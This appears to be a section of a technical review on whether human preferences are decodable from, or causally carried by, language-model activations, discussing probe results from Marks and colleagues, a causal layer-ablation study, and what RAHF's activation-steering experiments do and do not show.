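Activations could contain a preference in two ways. The preference may be decodable, meaning that a classifier can tell from the activations which response people would prefer. Or changing the activations may cause the model to give preferred answers. Neither implies the other, and neither shows that the model itself uses the decoded or altered pattern when it produces good answers.

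In an early study, *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024), Marks, Abdullah and colleagues showed that decoding can be easy. They trained four small models, from 70 million to about 2 billion weights, with DPO on either Anthropic's preference data or data that favoured toxic answers. They used another model to write positive, neutral and negative versions of the same texts. They then took the activations from the five layers whose weights had changed most, compressed them with sparse autoencoders, and trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the result. The probes separated positive from negative with at least 99.8% accuracy for every model and both tasks.

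That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the probe could use any difference between the texts themselves. The main results also don't include a probe trained on the same models before DPO, which could show whether feedback training added anything. A harder task gave a far weaker result. Marks and colleagues trained three of the models with PPO to write positive text, with rewards based on a list that scores individual words, and tested whether a probe could recover those scores. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.02 and 0.09. The probes got the sign right for 76% to 92% of words but barely recovered the ranking. One probe rated "precious" at −0.81, while the list gave it +2.7.

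When the researchers switched off the features that GPT-4 had picked out as relevant, the average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and didn't change in the third. So features that looked related to the feedback had only a modest effect on behaviour. The researchers say that their method does not mechanistically explain what the models had learnt. For RAHF, this means that a classifier that could tell preferred from dispreferred runs would prove very little, since the two runs contain different paragraphs.

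The September 2026 study *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* measures causes instead. It switches off one component of the model at a time and records how much the model's lean towards the preferred output falls or rises. A fall means the component had been supporting the preference, and a rise means it had been opposing it. The main experiment used ConFiQA, which tests whether a model answers from a supplied passage when the passage contradicts what it learned in training. In Llama-3-8B, 283 of 300 questions had at least one attention layer clearly supporting the passage-based answer and another clearly opposing it. On summarisation (with a different model and scoring scale) the figure was 289 of 300, and on writing positive film reviews it was only 28 of 300. The tasks can't be ranked by these counts because their thresholds differ, but opposition is evidently common.

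DPO changed the average layer's effect by a full point on the scale and switched the sign of 8 of the 32 layers, but 11 layers still opposed the preferred answer on average after training. A model that gives preferred answers can thus still contain a good deal of computation that opposes them.

A hidden state is the sum of what all the earlier components have added to it, so RAHF's difference vector gives the net result of many contributions. It doesn't show which components produced that result or whether some offset others, which makes it harder to interpret as a preference direction. A small difference vector might mean that the instructions had little effect, or that two large effects cancelled. The preferences in the study are narrower than helpfulness or harmlessness, and switching off a whole attention layer is a crude intervention that may damage the model in ways unrelated to the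 preference.

The same study chose attention heads, the sub-units of attention layers, in different ways and trained small corrections at them, which allows a rough comparison between decoding and causal effect. ITI, an older method, favours heads whose activations a simple classifier can read well, while the map of causal effects favours heads whose removal changes the preference. For ConFiQA, the numbers are the percentage of questions where the passage's answer appeared in the output. For summaries, they are the percentage that beat a human-written one.

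| How the heads were chosen | ConFiQA, Llama-3-8B | ConFiQA, Qwen2.5-14B | Summaries, GPT-J-6B | Summaries, Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, range of three draws | 62.5–66.1 | 61.4–74.9 | 45.2–50.7 | 48.3–48.6 |
| Easiest to read (ITI) | 85.6 | 75.2 | 46.8 | 50.2 |
| Largest causal effect | 78.6 | 83.5 | 54.6 | 56.1 |

The heads where a preference was easiest to read were the best ones to change in one case out of four. For summaries with GPT-J, they were no better than random heads. The comparison is imperfect because the methods also grouped their heads differently, but it gives reason to doubt that a preference is best changed where it is easiest to read.

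Tests of what an intervention causes can also mislead, because the result can depend on the score used. When corrections were applied throughout the answer on Llama-3-8B, the passage's answer appeared in 81.93% of outputs, up from 59.42% for the starting model, but the share of outputs that matched a correct answer in full fell from 3.71% to zero. When the corrections acted only on the prompt, the two scores were 82.52% and 64.65%. The two interventions were about equally successful by the looser score, but only the second produced exact matches. Something similar may happen in RAHF at α = 10, where SCIT's leaderboard average kept rising while its AlpacaEval score fell.

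All of RAHF's own experiments test the effect of adding the shift. Adding it is enough to change the answers and often to improve them, but these experiments can't establish that models which behave well rely on this direction. At α = 5, the target is a state that neither instruction produced, so the improvement could come from pushing the model into a state it never reaches on its own.

Showing that would take the opposite intervention: replacing the activations of a model that already gives preferred answers, such as the DPO model or Preferred-SFT, with the base model's along the difference vectors, as Minder and colleagues did with their fine-tuned models. If the model's AlpacaEval score dropped back towards the base model's, and removing random directions taken from its own activations lowered the score much less, the difference would be part of how that model expresses the preference.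 If the score hardly moved, RAHF would have found a way to produce preferred answers that differs from the one the model uses.
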